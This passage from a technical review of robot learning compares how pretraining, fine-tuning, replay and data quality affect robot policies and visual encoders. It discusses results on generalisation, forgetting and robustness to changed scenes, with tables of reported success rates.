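The editors differed in training length as well as number of tasks. The two-task editors trained for 250,000 updates, the 16-task editors for 100,000 and the 112-task editors for 481,250. Longer training cannot explain why the 16-task editors did better than the two-task ones, since they trained for fewer updates. But the two-task editors received about 20 times as many updates per task, so part of the harm may come from prolonged training on each task. Most of these results come from a single training run per editor.

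The original model normally carries out eight actions before it looks at the scene again, but these tests stopped it after five so that the editor could intervene. It succeeded on 41% of the held-out episodes with its usual eight actions, compared with 23% with five. A large part of the editors' gain over the 23% baseline therefore only recovers what the model lost by stopping early. The 112-task editors still did 7 to 17 percentage points better than the model with eight actions, while the 16-task editors at best roughly matched it.

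The capped editor's improvement also depended little on adapting its corrections to the scene. When Huang and colleagues replaced all its corrections with one fixed correction, averaged over the training tasks, success fell by only 3 points, which could be chance. The penalised correction editor and the replacement editor had learned corrections that depend on the situation, and the same substitution lowered their success by 12 and 18 points respectively.

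#### Limiting the correction

The harm depends partly on how far the editor moves the actions. When Huang and colleagues applied only half of each correction, all three 112-task editors did better. The capped editor gained most, rising from 49% to 58% while its harm fell from 11.5% to 5.6%. With only a quarter of each correction applied, the other two editors did worse than at full strength.

A more selective remedy is to reduce the correction only when the situation looks unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues tried this with several signals, including how far the scene was from those seen in training and how much the editors' outputs differed. None of these methods worked better than applying the same reduction everywhere. Zhao's system for the heavier walker successfully switched corrections on and off, but it only had to distinguish a normal body from a much heavier one.

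Making an editor's corrections smaller does not make up for training it on only a few tasks. In RoboTwin, a simulator with two-armed robots, Huang and colleagues trained an editor on four tasks for a different base policy. It raised success on those tasks from 75% to 84% but lowered it on 12 others from 71% to 25%. In a follow-up test, halving the correction reduced the share of episodes the editor harmed from 48% to 40%, but the policy still did worse with the editor than without it.

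#### Which kind of variety helps?

Updating the robot policy itself can produce the same pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) further trained the pretrained policy π0.5 to pick up objects in simulated homes. They used between one and 144 training tasks, each combining an object with a scene, then tested the policy on six objects not included in this further training.

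They compared three ways to learn from practice. The first and simplest fine-tunes the policy on its own successful attempts. The second leaves the policy unchanged and trains a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward an action will lead to. At each decision, the policy proposes 32 candidate actions and the robot executes the one with the highest estimate. The third, OGPO, uses a critic to train the policy itself.

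Practice on a single task made the policy worse on unseen objects. With practice on more tasks, the methods with a critic improved it by up to 39 percentage points on unseen objects and up to 58 on familiar objects in unseen scenes. Fine-tuning on successful attempts generalised much less well.

The type of variety mattered as well as the number of tasks. When Korniak and colleagues trained OGPO on one object in up to 16 scenes, it hardly improved on the original policy with new objects. Training it on many objects, each in one scene, improved results with both new objects and new scenes. A new object usually needs a different grasp, whereas a new scene mostly changes what the camera sees. This is a reason for developers who expect new objects to add objects to the training set before they add scenes.

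Task similarity explains some of the gains. Performance on forks and knives rose once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grasp, and later levelled off. On LIBERO, where tasks differ far more, Korniak and colleagues saw forgetting but no comparable gain on unseen tasks.

### Weights that no longer learn well

A pretrained network may start ahead on a new task but end up performing worse than one trained from random weights. One possible reason is *loss of plasticity*, where long training leaves the weights less able to change in useful ways. This would hurt performance even when the pretrained features are relevant to the new task.

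Huang and colleagues ran a test that could reveal such a problem. They trained editors on one new task at a time, starting either from the 112-task editor or from new weights, with three seeds each. The two tasks were putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a cabinet. The table shows success for the two penalised designs.

| Task and editor | Starting weights | After 1,000 updates | After 5,000 | After 25,000 |
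|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, replacement | pretrained | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| | new | 49% | 95% | 98% |
| Bowl, penalised correction | pretrained | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| | new | 60% | 92% | 99% |
| Wine, replacement | pretrained | 73% | 95% | 94% |
| | new | 78% | 92% | 91% |
| Wine, penalised correction | pretrained | 84% | 96% | 94% |
| | new | 98% | 91% | 96% |

The pretrained editors had a clear head start on the bowl task and none on the wine task. By 5,000 updates, nearly all the editors succeeded at least 90% of the time, so there is little sign that the pretrained weights had become hard to train. The early results come from only two seeds, and the large gap on the bowl task depends mostly on one slow run for each design.

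Pretraining roughly halved the critic's prediction error during training in all 18 matched pairs of runs across the three designs. But more accurate reward predictions led to little or no improvement in final success, which was already close to its maximum. A lower critic loss is therefore weak evidence that pretraining has helped the robot.

The capped editor came closest to the predicted pattern. After 10,000 updates, its average success rate over both tasks was 95% when it started from pretrained weights and 86% when it started from new ones. By 25,000 updates, the pretrained version had fallen behind on the wine task, with a success rate of 91%. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues saw a similar reversal when networks trained from scratch overtook their network pretrained on synthetic data.

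Loss of plasticity is only a hypothesis in these cases. A small reversal could be due to chance, given three seeds and success rates near the ceiling, or to features that fit the old tasks better than the new one. A more direct test would be to reset part of the pretrained network and check whether it then learns better from the same data.

A network's difficulty in learning a task need not come from pretraining. In the Atari experiments, the researchers trained whole networks from random weights by reinforcement learning, and a small three-layer network often beat the much larger ResNet-50. They attribute this to overfitting and to the data changing as the agent improves, which seems to affect large networks more. A pretrained ResNet-50 that learned poorly might have the same problem.

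### Fine-tuning that overwrites useful features

Freezing an encoder protects its features but also preserves their faults, which may be why frozen SMART encoders failed in harder environments.

The Atari Pre-training Benchmark shows that freezing a pretrained encoder can lower scores even on games from the pretraining data. With the smaller ResNet-18 encoder, a network trained entirely from random weights on expert play scored 0.25 on these games, while the best of four frozen pretrained encoders scored 0.18. On the ten similar games, training from scratch scored 0.16, about the same as three of the four frozen encoders. With the larger ResNet-50, frozen encoders pretrained on video slightly outperformed full training from scratch, so freezing does less harm when the encoder is good enough.

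Fine-tuning avoids this limit, but the new data may cover only some of the situations in which the old features were useful. Korniak and colleagues measured the trade-off by fine-tuning π0.5 on its successful attempts at 64 tasks, updating either the whole model or only its action module.

Updating the whole model gave success rates more than 12 points higher on both the training tasks and unseen scenes. But it lowered success on unseen objects by 10.6 points relative to the original policy, while updating only the action module lowered it by 2.2 points. The better choice depends on whether the robot will encounter new objects. Cowling's experiments with π0.5 could not show this trade-off because they used only one task.

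The amount of forgetting also varies between objects within a single policy. OGPO, which updates the policy with the help of a critic, did well on forks and knives but succeeded only 12% of the time with wine bottles after training on 144 tasks, far below the original policy. The method that left the policy frozen and used a critic to choose among its proposals reached 44% on wine bottles. The original policy could evidently produce suitable actions for the bottle, and fine-tuning had made them rarer.

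Even so, OGPO had the best average on unseen objects, so changing the weights does not always harm generalisation. The outcome depends on the training signal and on whether the training tasks resemble the new ones. Average performance can improve even when performance on one object drops severely.

#### Keeping old skills with old data

Huang and colleagues' editors quickly forgot old tasks when trained on a single new one. Before this training, they succeeded on at least 84% of episodes across 16 old tasks. After 25,000 updates on the new task alone, the average success rate on the old tasks was 23% for the replacement editor, 25% for the penalised correction editor and 5% for the capped editor. The policy without an editor succeeded about 24% of the time on the same tasks, so the capped editor, which had greatly improved the policy's performance, now made it much worse.

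The remedy tested was *replay*, which mixes old recordings into the new training data. Half of every batch came from the new task and half from the 16 old ones. The penalised correction editor then kept a success rate of 54% on the old tasks, more than twice the rate without replay. It also reached 98% on the new task, so the old data did not visibly hurt its performance there. The capped editor improved from 5% to 21%, which was still below the policy without an editor.

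Replay protects only what the stored recordings cover. The experiment tested the same 16 tasks that supplied the recordings and did not measure what happened to the other 96. Replay also requires developers to keep the old data, which users of someone else's pretrained model may not have. Those users can still keep the original weights and use a separately trained editor only for the task it was trained on.

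## Do pretrained visual encoders cope with changed scenes?

Developers can take a visual encoder pretrained on photographs, or on video of people using their hands, then freeze it and train only a small control policy on its features. Such images are much easier to obtain than robot recordings. They also show many more rooms, objects and kinds of light, so the policy might keep working when someone dims the lamps or replaces the table.

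| Encoder | Built for | Training images | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | manipulation | first-person video of people | give similar features to frames close in time, and match videos to descriptions |
| VIP | manipulation | first-person video of people | estimate how close a frame is to a goal |
| MVP | manipulation | images of people handling objects | fill in hidden parts of an image |
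| DINO | general vision | about a million photographs | give matching features to altered copies of a photograph |
| DINOv2 | general vision | 142 million photographs | much the same, plus filling in hidden parts |
| CLIP | general vision | 400 million captioned images | match images to captions |

### New to the policy, or new to the encoder as well?

Suppose a policy learned to reach a red cube and now has to reach a blue one. If the encoder's training images included blue cubes, the colour is new only to the policy. Otherwise, the encoder's features may be unreliable.

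Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, tested the two cases separately. Their robot was a simulated three-jointed finger that had to touch or push a cube. They trained 240 encoders on images of this setup, with cubes in eight colours, to compress each image into ten numbers and reconstruct it from them. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies by reinforcement learning, using only four of the colours.

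The other four colours were new to the policies but not to the encoder. With these, policies that had scored well in training also tended to score well. With colours that were new to the encoder too, the training score no longer predicted how well a policy would do. A test that needs little compute was a better predictor. The researchers trained a small network to read the cube's position from the features, then measured its error on images with the new colours. Encoders with low error tended to produce robust policies. *Disentangled* features, in which each number represents one property of the scene, gave no advantage over other features that contained the same information.

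Many policies were surprisingly robust. When a sphere in an unfamiliar colour replaced the cube, almost 70% of the policies still brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. The researchers also tried 50 policies on the real robot, choosing ones whose encoders had done well on the test with real images. About 80% of them came within 5 cm of a green or blue cube, without any training on the real robot. But these encoders had learned from images of the same finger and stage, so they faced a much smaller change than encoders that go from internet photographs to a robot's workspace. The experiment also had no baseline trained from scratch, so it cannot show that pretraining caused the robustness.

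### Are encoders built for manipulation more robust?

In *What Makes Pre-trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 frozen encoders on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a microwave and hammering a nail. They trained small policies by behaviour cloning in an unchanged scene. They then tested the policies, without retraining, in scenes with different lighting, different textures, or one, three or nine added household objects. The comparison took about 9,000 evaluations.

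In the original scene, R3M and VIP comfortably beat the standard encoders. Once the scene changed, the best of the four manipulation encoders ranked only seventh of the 15. The success rate of one version of MVP fell from 40% to 7%. DINO beat all the manipulation encoders in the main comparison under every kind of change except added objects in Meta-World, even though its training set was smaller and contained no video of people handling things.

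Vision transformers were more robust when their attention picked out objects, an ability nobody had trained for. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to decide how much each patch contributes to a summary of the whole. In some of these networks, the patches with high weights trace the outline of an object. Burns and colleagues scored this with the *Jaccard index*, which is the area shared by the attention map and the true object, divided by the total area the two cover together. Encoders with a higher index kept more of their success in changed scenes and with more added objects. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs and a preference for shape over texture were both poor predictors for these networks.

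The real-robot check was small and compared only two encoders. With the lighting direction and the object's position changed, a policy using MoCo-v3, a general encoder with a high index, picked up a screwdriver in four of ten attempts, while one using MVP failed every time. By the standard of Cowling's repeated tests, this difference could be due to chance.

Later results limit both findings. Dong and colleagues found that segmentation ability predicted success well in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator where the robot has to locate objects accurately, but poorly in their other environments, including Meta-World. This may be compatible with the result from Burns and colleagues, who were predicting success after a change rather than success in general. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) reports that its encoder, which was built for control, had the highest success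 of any it tested under every change of lighting and every added distractor, in three tasks. Encoders designed for robots therefore do not necessarily share the weakness of R3M, VIP and MVP.

The best encoder may depend on the kind of change. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trained policies with the extra objective of predicting a pretrained encoder's features for a future frame, and tried several encoders. DINOv2 worked best under sensor noise and changed object layouts, while an encoder from the Qwen family worked best under changed lighting and backgrounds.

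### When the pretraining video does not match the task

In all these tests, the scene changed after the policy was trained. The shift is milder when the pretraining video differs from the target task but the policy can still train on some demonstrations from the target. In *What Makes Representation Learning from Videos Hard for Control?*, Zhao, Karamcheti and colleagues created such mismatches one at a time in simulation. They pretrained encoders on 200 short robot videos, trained policies on 5 to 100 demonstrations, and compared each result with that of an encoder pretrained on video of the target itself.

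| What differed in the video | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | up to 21 points below matched video, and worse than training from scratch | 8 to 12 points below |
| Object colours | 11 points below | 8 points below |
| Robot arm | no better than training from scratch | 11 points below, with twice the frozen encoder's success |

Fine-tuning in two stages recovered much of the loss. The policy was first trained with the encoder frozen, and then both were trained together. In a comparison on five new tasks, this worked better than either freezing the encoder throughout or fine-tuning everything from the start. The usual explanation for why fine-tuning everything from the start does worse is that an untrained policy produces misleading updates, which distort the pretrained features before the policy has learned anything.

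To vary the quality of the behaviour in the pretraining videos, Zhao and colleagues added noise to the robot's actions until it almost never completed the task. On a cube-lifting task, frozen encoders pretrained on the noisiest videos gave success rates below 5%, but with fine-tuning they did better than encoders pretrained on nearly perfect demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to variety, since random movements take the robot through more situations than an expert does.

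Human video has no record of motor commands, but in these tests encoders that predicted the next frame without the action did about as well as encoders that received it. Rakelly and colleagues' gripper example would suggest that missing actions are a serious handicap, but that example relied on random actions. These videos showed a robot working on a task, so the earlier frames may have revealed much of what it would do next.

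### A disagreement in model-based reinforcement learning

A *model-based* agent learns to predict how its features and rewards will change after each action, and uses these predictions to plan or to practise. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two widely used examples, normally train their encoders from scratch.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues, in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reported in 2024 that pretrained encoders did not help model-based agents. They combined frozen encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2, R3M and VIP, with two model-based algorithms and trained on ten tasks. The colours, sizes, objects or positions in each task varied at random, and the researchers used 80% of the possible variations for training and 20% for testing. Agents with pretrained encoders learned no faster than agents trained from scratch and did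 no better on the held-out variations. In the Control Suite they did worse. Even agents whose encoders were pretrained on images from the tasks themselves did worse than agents trained from scratch.

Schneider and colleagues examined the agents' predictions on pendulum-swingup to find the cause. With pretrained encoders, the agents predicted their next features about as accurately as before, and this accuracy was only weakly related to their scores (r = −0.22, p = 0.4). Errors in predicted reward were more strongly related to scores (r = −0.66, p = 0.004). Training an encoder together with the agent favours similar features for states with similar rewards, but training it on photographs does not. This is only a partial explanation, because one pretrained encoder allowed accurate reward predictions and still did badly.

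Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025), in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came to the opposite conclusion with DreamerV3. In one task, a robot arm picked up household objects from a table. The mild test used held-out objects in slightly different places, as Schneider and colleagues had done, and training from scratch again did better. The hard test also replaced the light wooden tabletop with a darker one, which reversed the ranking. In a second task, the agent learned to drive in clear, sunny weather and was tested in fog, rain and darkness.

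Jones and colleagues put a random policy at 0 on their scale, so a loss of more than 100% means doing worse than random.

| Change after training | Loss when trained from scratch | Loss with the most robust pretrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Darker tabletop | 106% | 28% (DINOv2, last quarter of its layers fine-tuned) |
| Cloud, fog and rain | 79% | 6% (DINOv2, frozen) |
| Darkness with heavy fog or rain | 87% | 33% (DINOv2, frozen) |

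The right-hand column shows the best of six pretrained variants, with three seeds each, which makes pretraining look somewhat better than it is, but this bias is far too small to explain the collapse in the middle column.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the tests were designed. When object colours vary throughout training, a network that starts from random weights can learn to ignore colour, and a held-out colour then causes it little trouble. Training has already provided the robustness expected from pretraining. Jones and colleagues never varied the tabletop during training, so the network was not penalised for relying on its texture. Pretraining helps here because the encoder has already processed many textures and kinds of weather. Both tabletop tests used the same trained agents, so differences in algorithm or simulator cannot explain why the ranking reversed.

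The harder test is more realistic because developers can rarely list in advance everything that might change around a robot. If they can list and simulate the changes, Schneider and colleagues' result suggests they may not need a pretrained encoder.

#### How much fine-tuning is safe?

Jones and colleagues also compared frozen encoders with partly and fully fine-tuned ones. Fully fine-tuned agents scored well in the original tabletop scene, but after the texture changed they failed as the baseline did, and their wrist cameras turned away from the table. The attention maps of a fully fine-tuned CLIP encoder were spread over the tabletop instead of concentrated on the object. In three of four comparisons, fine-tuning only the last quarter of the layers gave the highest score under the hardest change.

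The fully fine-tuned encoders had also lost most of their ability to classify ImageNet photographs, a sign that training had overwritten the original features. Across all the pretrained variants, both this ability and the Jaccard index correlated strongly with scores under the hardest changes (r between 0.80 and 0.92). These correlations compare the same two encoders at different stages of fine-tuning, so they may mostly measure how much of the original features had been overwritten, and may be weaker support for Burns and colleagues than they appear.

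### Changing one thing at a time

The driving test combined fog, rain and darkness, so it cannot show which of them reduced performance. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, tested such factors separately. They trained agents to find a particular object, such as a bed, in one of five simulated houses. They then changed one aspect of the house's appearance that had not varied in training, while keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same.

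| What changed | Average success, eight types of agent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% |
| Added clutter | 94% |
| Lighting | 92% |
| Other objects' appearance | 90% |
| Sky | 89% |
| Goal object's appearance | 86% |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 66% |

New surfaces did by far the most harm on average. They also changed more of the image than anything else, but the size of the change does not fully explain the harm. Replacing the bed or fridge with a different one barely altered the overall distribution of colours, yet it cut the success rate of an agent trained from scratch with PPO from 94% to 58%, evidently because the agent had learned to recognise one particular bed. New lighting altered the colours about five times as much and did that agent no harm.

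Srivastava and colleagues then applied all the changes at once.

| Agent | Original house | All changes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained from scratch | 94% | 29% |
| PPO on frozen MAE (fills in hidden patches) | 92% | 25% |
| PPO on frozen I-JEPA (predicts features of hidden patches) | 90% | 37% |
| PPO on frozen DINOv2 | 92% | 66% |
| TD-MPC2, trained from scratch | 99% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2 on frozen DINOv2 | 99% | 83% |

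DINOv2 features helped both algorithms, including one for which Schneider and colleagues had found no benefit. MAE features were no better than training from scratch, so one can infer little about an encoder's robustness from the fact that it was pretrained. DINOv2 is also a larger network than the other two and was trained on more images, so the experiment does not show how much of its benefit came from its training objective.

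Srivastava and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why their results differ from those of Schneider and colleagues. The earlier study varied the appearance of scenes during training, its scenes looked less like photographs of real rooms, and its agents received the features through a single linear layer. Srivastava and colleagues tested none of these explanations. But Jones and colleagues also used a single layer, and their tabletop came from the same family of simulators, so varied training is the best supported of the three.

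New surfaces lowered average success from 96% to 87% in one house but from 90% to 32% in another. Each agent learned only one goal in one house, so it could memorise the route and use a patterned wall as a landmark. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because repainting removed landmarks that the agent had reasonably relied on.

### Similar images that need different actions

Frozen features can cause problems even when the scene stays the same. When a robot picks up a small block, its gripper goes down, closes and comes back up. The images on the way down and on the way up are almost identical, and so are their features, but the correct actions are opposite. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) call this *temporal entanglement* in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*. A policy that receives the same features with two different target actions can at best learn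 a compromise between them.

As a remedy, they encoded the number of steps since the start of the episode as 64 numbers and gave these to the policy along with the features. This raised success significantly across 14 encoders and ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. VIP, whose training already involves the order of frames, gained about 15%. Giving the policy the last three observations and the differences between them helped less, probably because successive features are so similar that the differences are close to zero.

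In a long task with several stages, the step number may be a poor guide to which stage the robot has reached. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest restarting the count after each stage, which would require a way to detect that the stage is complete.

### Keeping the background out

The same researchers attribute much of the fragility in changed scenes to the usual practice of giving a policy one vector that summarises the whole image. The vector describes the tabletop as well as the block, so a policy trained on 25 demonstrations at one table may come to depend on both.

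They therefore let the policy choose among the patches. Each patch i has a feature vector, from which trained layers compute a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. A trained query q determines the weights:

summary = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors, and the weights add up to 1. Training on the demonstrations updates q and the two layers but leaves the encoder frozen. Patches that do not help predict the expert's action can therefore receive almost no weight.

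Choosing among image patches raised average success only from 63.1% to 66.4% in the original scenes. Under new lighting and tabletop textures, it helped in almost every task and tripled success in some. A policy network with the same number of extra parameters but no choice of patches did not perform as well. The frozen features evidently already contained the useful information, but the usual summary mixed it with the background. Encoders trained to fill in hidden patches gained most, while CLIP gained nothing, possibly because its training focuses on whole images.

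#### One vector per object

In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) impose more structure with a network that sorts DINOv2's patch features into ten *slots*. The slots compete for patches over several rounds until each describes one part of the scene, ideally a single object. The network learns without object labels, by reconstructing the patch features from the slots. The policy then receives ten vectors instead of 196. The table shows success after a change of scene, with all encoders frozen. Each real-robot figure comes from 48 attempts.

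| Features | Simulation: distractors | Simulation: textures | Simulation: lighting | Real robot: distractors | Real robot: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, one vector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv2, all patches | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Slots, pretrained on photographs | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
| Slots, pretrained on robot video | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

The second and third rows are the most informative to compare because both use DINOv2. Slots raised success under new textures and lighting but lowered it with distractors in simulation. The attention maps show that success fell because, when there are more objects than slots, a distractor's features leak into the slot that describes the gripper or the target. Chapin and colleagues call this *slot merging*.

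More slots reduce the leakage. With robot-video pretraining and 20 slots, success with distractors rose to 60%, but success in the original scene fell from 76% with ten slots to about 61%. The extra slots probably split single objects into parts, which gives the policy more vectors to process. To choose the number of slots well, a developer would have to know how cluttered the robot's surroundings will be.

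#### Hiding or discarding appearance during training

Two other remedies change how the policy is trained and do not fix the number of objects. *Training-Time Partial Visual Evidence in World-Action Models* (2026) hides parts of the camera images during training. With ordinary training, its two-armed robot succeeded 80.7% of the time in the original scene but about 1% of the time on two unfamiliar tabletops. With partly hidden training images, it succeeded 78.0% and 65.3% of the time on those tabletops, and 86.0% of the time in the original scene. Hiding parts of the images gives the policy less opportunity to depend on the table, because it cannot rely on any one region being visible.

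*Mask World Model* (2026) trains a model to predict the future outlines of objects, which contain no colour or texture. On a real robot, the resulting policy succeeded 56.3% of the time under new lighting, 42.5% with new colours and 27.5% with a new background, where a comparison policy succeeded 3.8% of the time. The policy still did worst when the large surfaces around the task changed, as Srivastava and colleagues' agents did.

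To address that weakness, Srivastava and colleagues propose training an encoder on pairs of images that show the same room before and after redecoration, though they have not yet tested the idea. The encoder would have to give both images the same features, so the features could record the walls' positions but not their colour. The training would also need to take account of the task, because an encoder that discards too much detail might no longer distinguish the bed from the sofa.

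## How much does it matter if the data are random, noisy or poor?

Poor data usually do much more harm to a policy that copies the recorded actions than to an encoder that learns how the world responds to those actions. The harm also depends on what is wrong with the data, because "low quality" covers several faults.

| Fault | Example | What the recordings still show correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | a walker driven by random motor commands | how the body responds to each command |
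| Early exploration | an agent that has barely begun to learn | the same, usually over a wider range of postures |
| Unskilled or inconsistent demonstrators | an operator who hesitates or drops the object | how the robot and the objects move |
| Wrong action labels | hand movements estimated inaccurately from video | how the scene changes, but not what caused the change |
| Narrow coverage | an expert who always takes the same path | the right actions, but only along that path |

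The dynamics s′ = f(s, a) do not depend on how the action was chosen, so an encoder trained on forward or inverse dynamics can learn from failed movements as well as successful ones. Random actions even have an advantage, because an expert's action depends so closely on the observation that a network can often predict what happens next without using the action.

Behaviour cloning lacks this protection. The policy that minimises squared error outputs the average recorded action for each observation, π(o) = E[a | o]. If the recorded actions were motor commands drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, that average would be zero for every observation, and the policy would leave the motors idle.

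Wrong labels and narrow coverage can also hurt the encoder. It cannot learn the effect of an action from mislabelled examples, or learn about states that never appear in the data. *EgoForesight* (2026) adds 20,000 hours of first-person human video with noisy action labels to its pretraining data, and its training method accounts for how reliable each label is.

### Pretraining on random actions

Sun and colleagues pretrained SMART on two datasets of the same size. The *exploratory* dataset contained the first 80,000 steps of five agents that each trained for a million steps, and the *random* dataset contained only random actions. After pretraining on random data, SMART still clearly beat training from scratch on all ten of their standard tasks.

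Two other methods were less resilient. A Decision Transformer, which also learns from rewards, did about as well as SMART with exploratory data but fell well behind with random data. Random play on these tasks earns little reward, so the rewards the model learned from were very different from those it needed later. ACL, which hides parts of a recording and learns to identify them by a contrastive loss, no longer beat training from scratch when the data were random.

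Variety across tasks also seems to have protected SMART against random data. When Sun and colleagues pretrained the same network on random data from the target task alone, it sometimes performed worse than a network trained from scratch. This never happened with exploratory data. However, the multi-task network had about five times as much data, which may partly explain the protection.

Premier-TACO also lost little when pretrained on random data. Zheng and colleagues compared this version with one pretrained on recordings sampled from an agent's whole training history, which are better than SMART's exploratory data. The two versions performed about equally on most held-out Control Suite tasks and differed slightly on a few. Both did far better than training from scratch.

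Both experiments used good data in the second stage. Premier-TACO's policies learned from expert demonstrations. SMART's policies learned either from an agent's best episodes or from a sample of its full training history, which included rewards that distinguished good episodes from bad ones. The results therefore show that an encoder can tolerate random pretraining data when the policy is trained on better data, but not that a robot can learn a task from random data alone.

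The Control Suite is also a favourable place to try pretraining on random data, because a random command always moves the body. A robot arm that moves at random may never touch the object it is supposed to lift. This may be why frozen encoders pretrained on very noisy videos did so badly in Zhao, Karamcheti and colleagues' cube-lifting experiment.

#### When the agent has to collect its own data

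Sun and colleagues found a case where random pretraining data did lasting harm. They used the Online Decision Transformer, which first learns from recordings and then improves by trying actions itself. After pretraining on random recordings of two simulated bodies, it settled on a poor policy despite this online training. Adding SMART's losses helped, especially when they were kept during online training, but the agent still did not perform as well as one pretrained on better data.

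Sun and colleagues suspect the network had overfitted to random behaviour and so failed to explore well. Their main experiments did not depend on exploration because they used existing recordings of good behaviour. Here the pretrained network also chose the actions that produced its later training data, so poor behaviour learned in pretraining could limit what it learned later.

### The same recordings can help an encoder and hurt a policy

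*DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest comparison. Its dataset has a million steps for each combination of task, visual distraction and skill level. The *expert* recordings come from an agent that had reached 95% of its final score, the *medium* ones from an agent at 50%, and the *mixed* ones from eight stages between zero and 50%.

In one experiment, Ortiz and colleagues used only 20 expert episodes to train a policy and tried two ways of adding the mixed recordings. Training the policy to copy both the mixed recordings and the expert episodes made it perform worse than training it on the expert episodes alone. Pretraining an encoder on the mixed recordings, freezing it and then training the policy on the expert episodes made the policy perform better, especially with visual distractions.

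The encoder did about equally well whether it was pretrained by inverse dynamics or by behaviour cloning. So even copying mediocre actions can produce useful features, as long as the developer then discards the policy that copied them. This is because a network has to find the walker's legs in the image to predict its actions, whether those actions are good or bad.

#### Why plain behaviour cloning won the main comparison

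Pretraining did not help in the benchmark's main test, where behaviour cloning from random weights was the best method overall. Inverse-dynamics pretraining roughly matched it on walking and running tasks, while the other pretrained encoders generally did worse. In maze navigation, every kind of pretraining lowered the score. A frozen DINO encoder scored 594 out of 1,000 on the walker task without distractions and 33 with a moving background, but DINO is poorly suited to the benchmark's tiny images, which were padded to fit it.

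In this test, the encoders other than DINO learned from the same million steps as the policy, so their pretraining could not add any new data. The cloned network also had the advantage of adjusting its encoder to the task, while the pretrained encoders stayed frozen. The result is good evidence against adding a separate pretraining stage when expert demonstrations are plentiful, but little evidence about what to do when they are scarce.

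A third experiment used recordings of an expert ant walking to a different goal in each episode. The images did not show the goal, so the ant's skilled actions looked inconsistent. Pretraining on these recordings helped policies that were then trained on ten demonstrations of one fixed route. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' argument about hidden goals implies that inverse dynamics should work better here, but encoders pretrained by cloning did better. The ant's leg movements evidently did not cancel out as the actions do in the extreme case Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe.

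### When the policy's own demonstrations are poor

Ortiz and colleagues also tested the effect of training the policy itself on worse recordings. Without distractions, policies cloned from expert, medium, mixed and random recordings of the walker scored 948, 529, 202 and 24. Each policy scored close to or below the average of its recordings, and cloning gave it no way to pick out the better episodes.

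Visual distractions can reverse the order. The table shows scores for plain behaviour cloning. The distraction combines a video background, a moving camera and changes in the body's colour.

| Body | Scene | Expert recordings | Medium recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | plain | 948 | 529 |
| Walker | distracting | 913 | 524 |
| Cheetah | plain | 861 | 460 |
| Cheetah | distracting | 329 | 417 |
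| Humanoid | plain | 587 | 406 |
| Humanoid | distracting | 82 | 238 |

The humanoid trained on medium recordings scored almost three times as high in the distracting scene as the one trained on expert recordings. Ortiz and colleagues attribute such differences to coverage. A less skilled agent gets into more situations and shows what to do in them, which matters once distractions make the copying policy less accurate. Alternatively, the medium agent's gait may be easier to imitate. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

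Rewards could in principle let a policy learn from poor data without copying its faults, but in DMC-VB an offline reinforcement-learning method usually scored lower than plain cloning. Newer algorithms can do better. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) tested methods on manipulation data from experts with random noise added to their actions, which widens coverage but makes learning harder. On the noisy version of a three-cube task, the paper's method lost only a little performance, while all but one of the competing methods failed completely.

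#### Shaky hands and wrong actions

How much a bad demonstration hurts depends on whether its errors cancel out. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested this in a simple simulation of a robot arm carrying an object to a goal. Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations, either with minor defects, such as shaky movements and recordings cut off halfway, or with an early release, where the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object.

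He then tried to remove the damaged demonstrations with automatic filters. The detection score in the table is the chance that a filter ranks an intact demonstration above a damaged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the filter ranks every damaged demonstration above every intact one. Every policy learned from 150 demonstrations, so the differences between policies do not come from the amount of data.

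| Filter | Minor defects: detection | Minor defects: policy success | Early release: detection | Early release: policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55% | – | 36% |
| Perfect, using the hidden labels | – | 72% | – | 63% |
| Outliers in the action statistics | 0.97 | 71% | 0.54 | 35% |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.48 | 70% | 0.24 | 27% |
| Variability of actions | 0.00 | 41% | 0.47 | 31% |
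| Distance to the most similar trajectories | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48% |
| Agreement with the average trajectory | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37% |

The policy's performance fell by 27 percentage points with early release and by 17 with minor defects. Bedi explains that shaking pushes the arm in all directions and averages out over many demonstrations, while with early release the policy always learns the same wrong action at the same point in the task.

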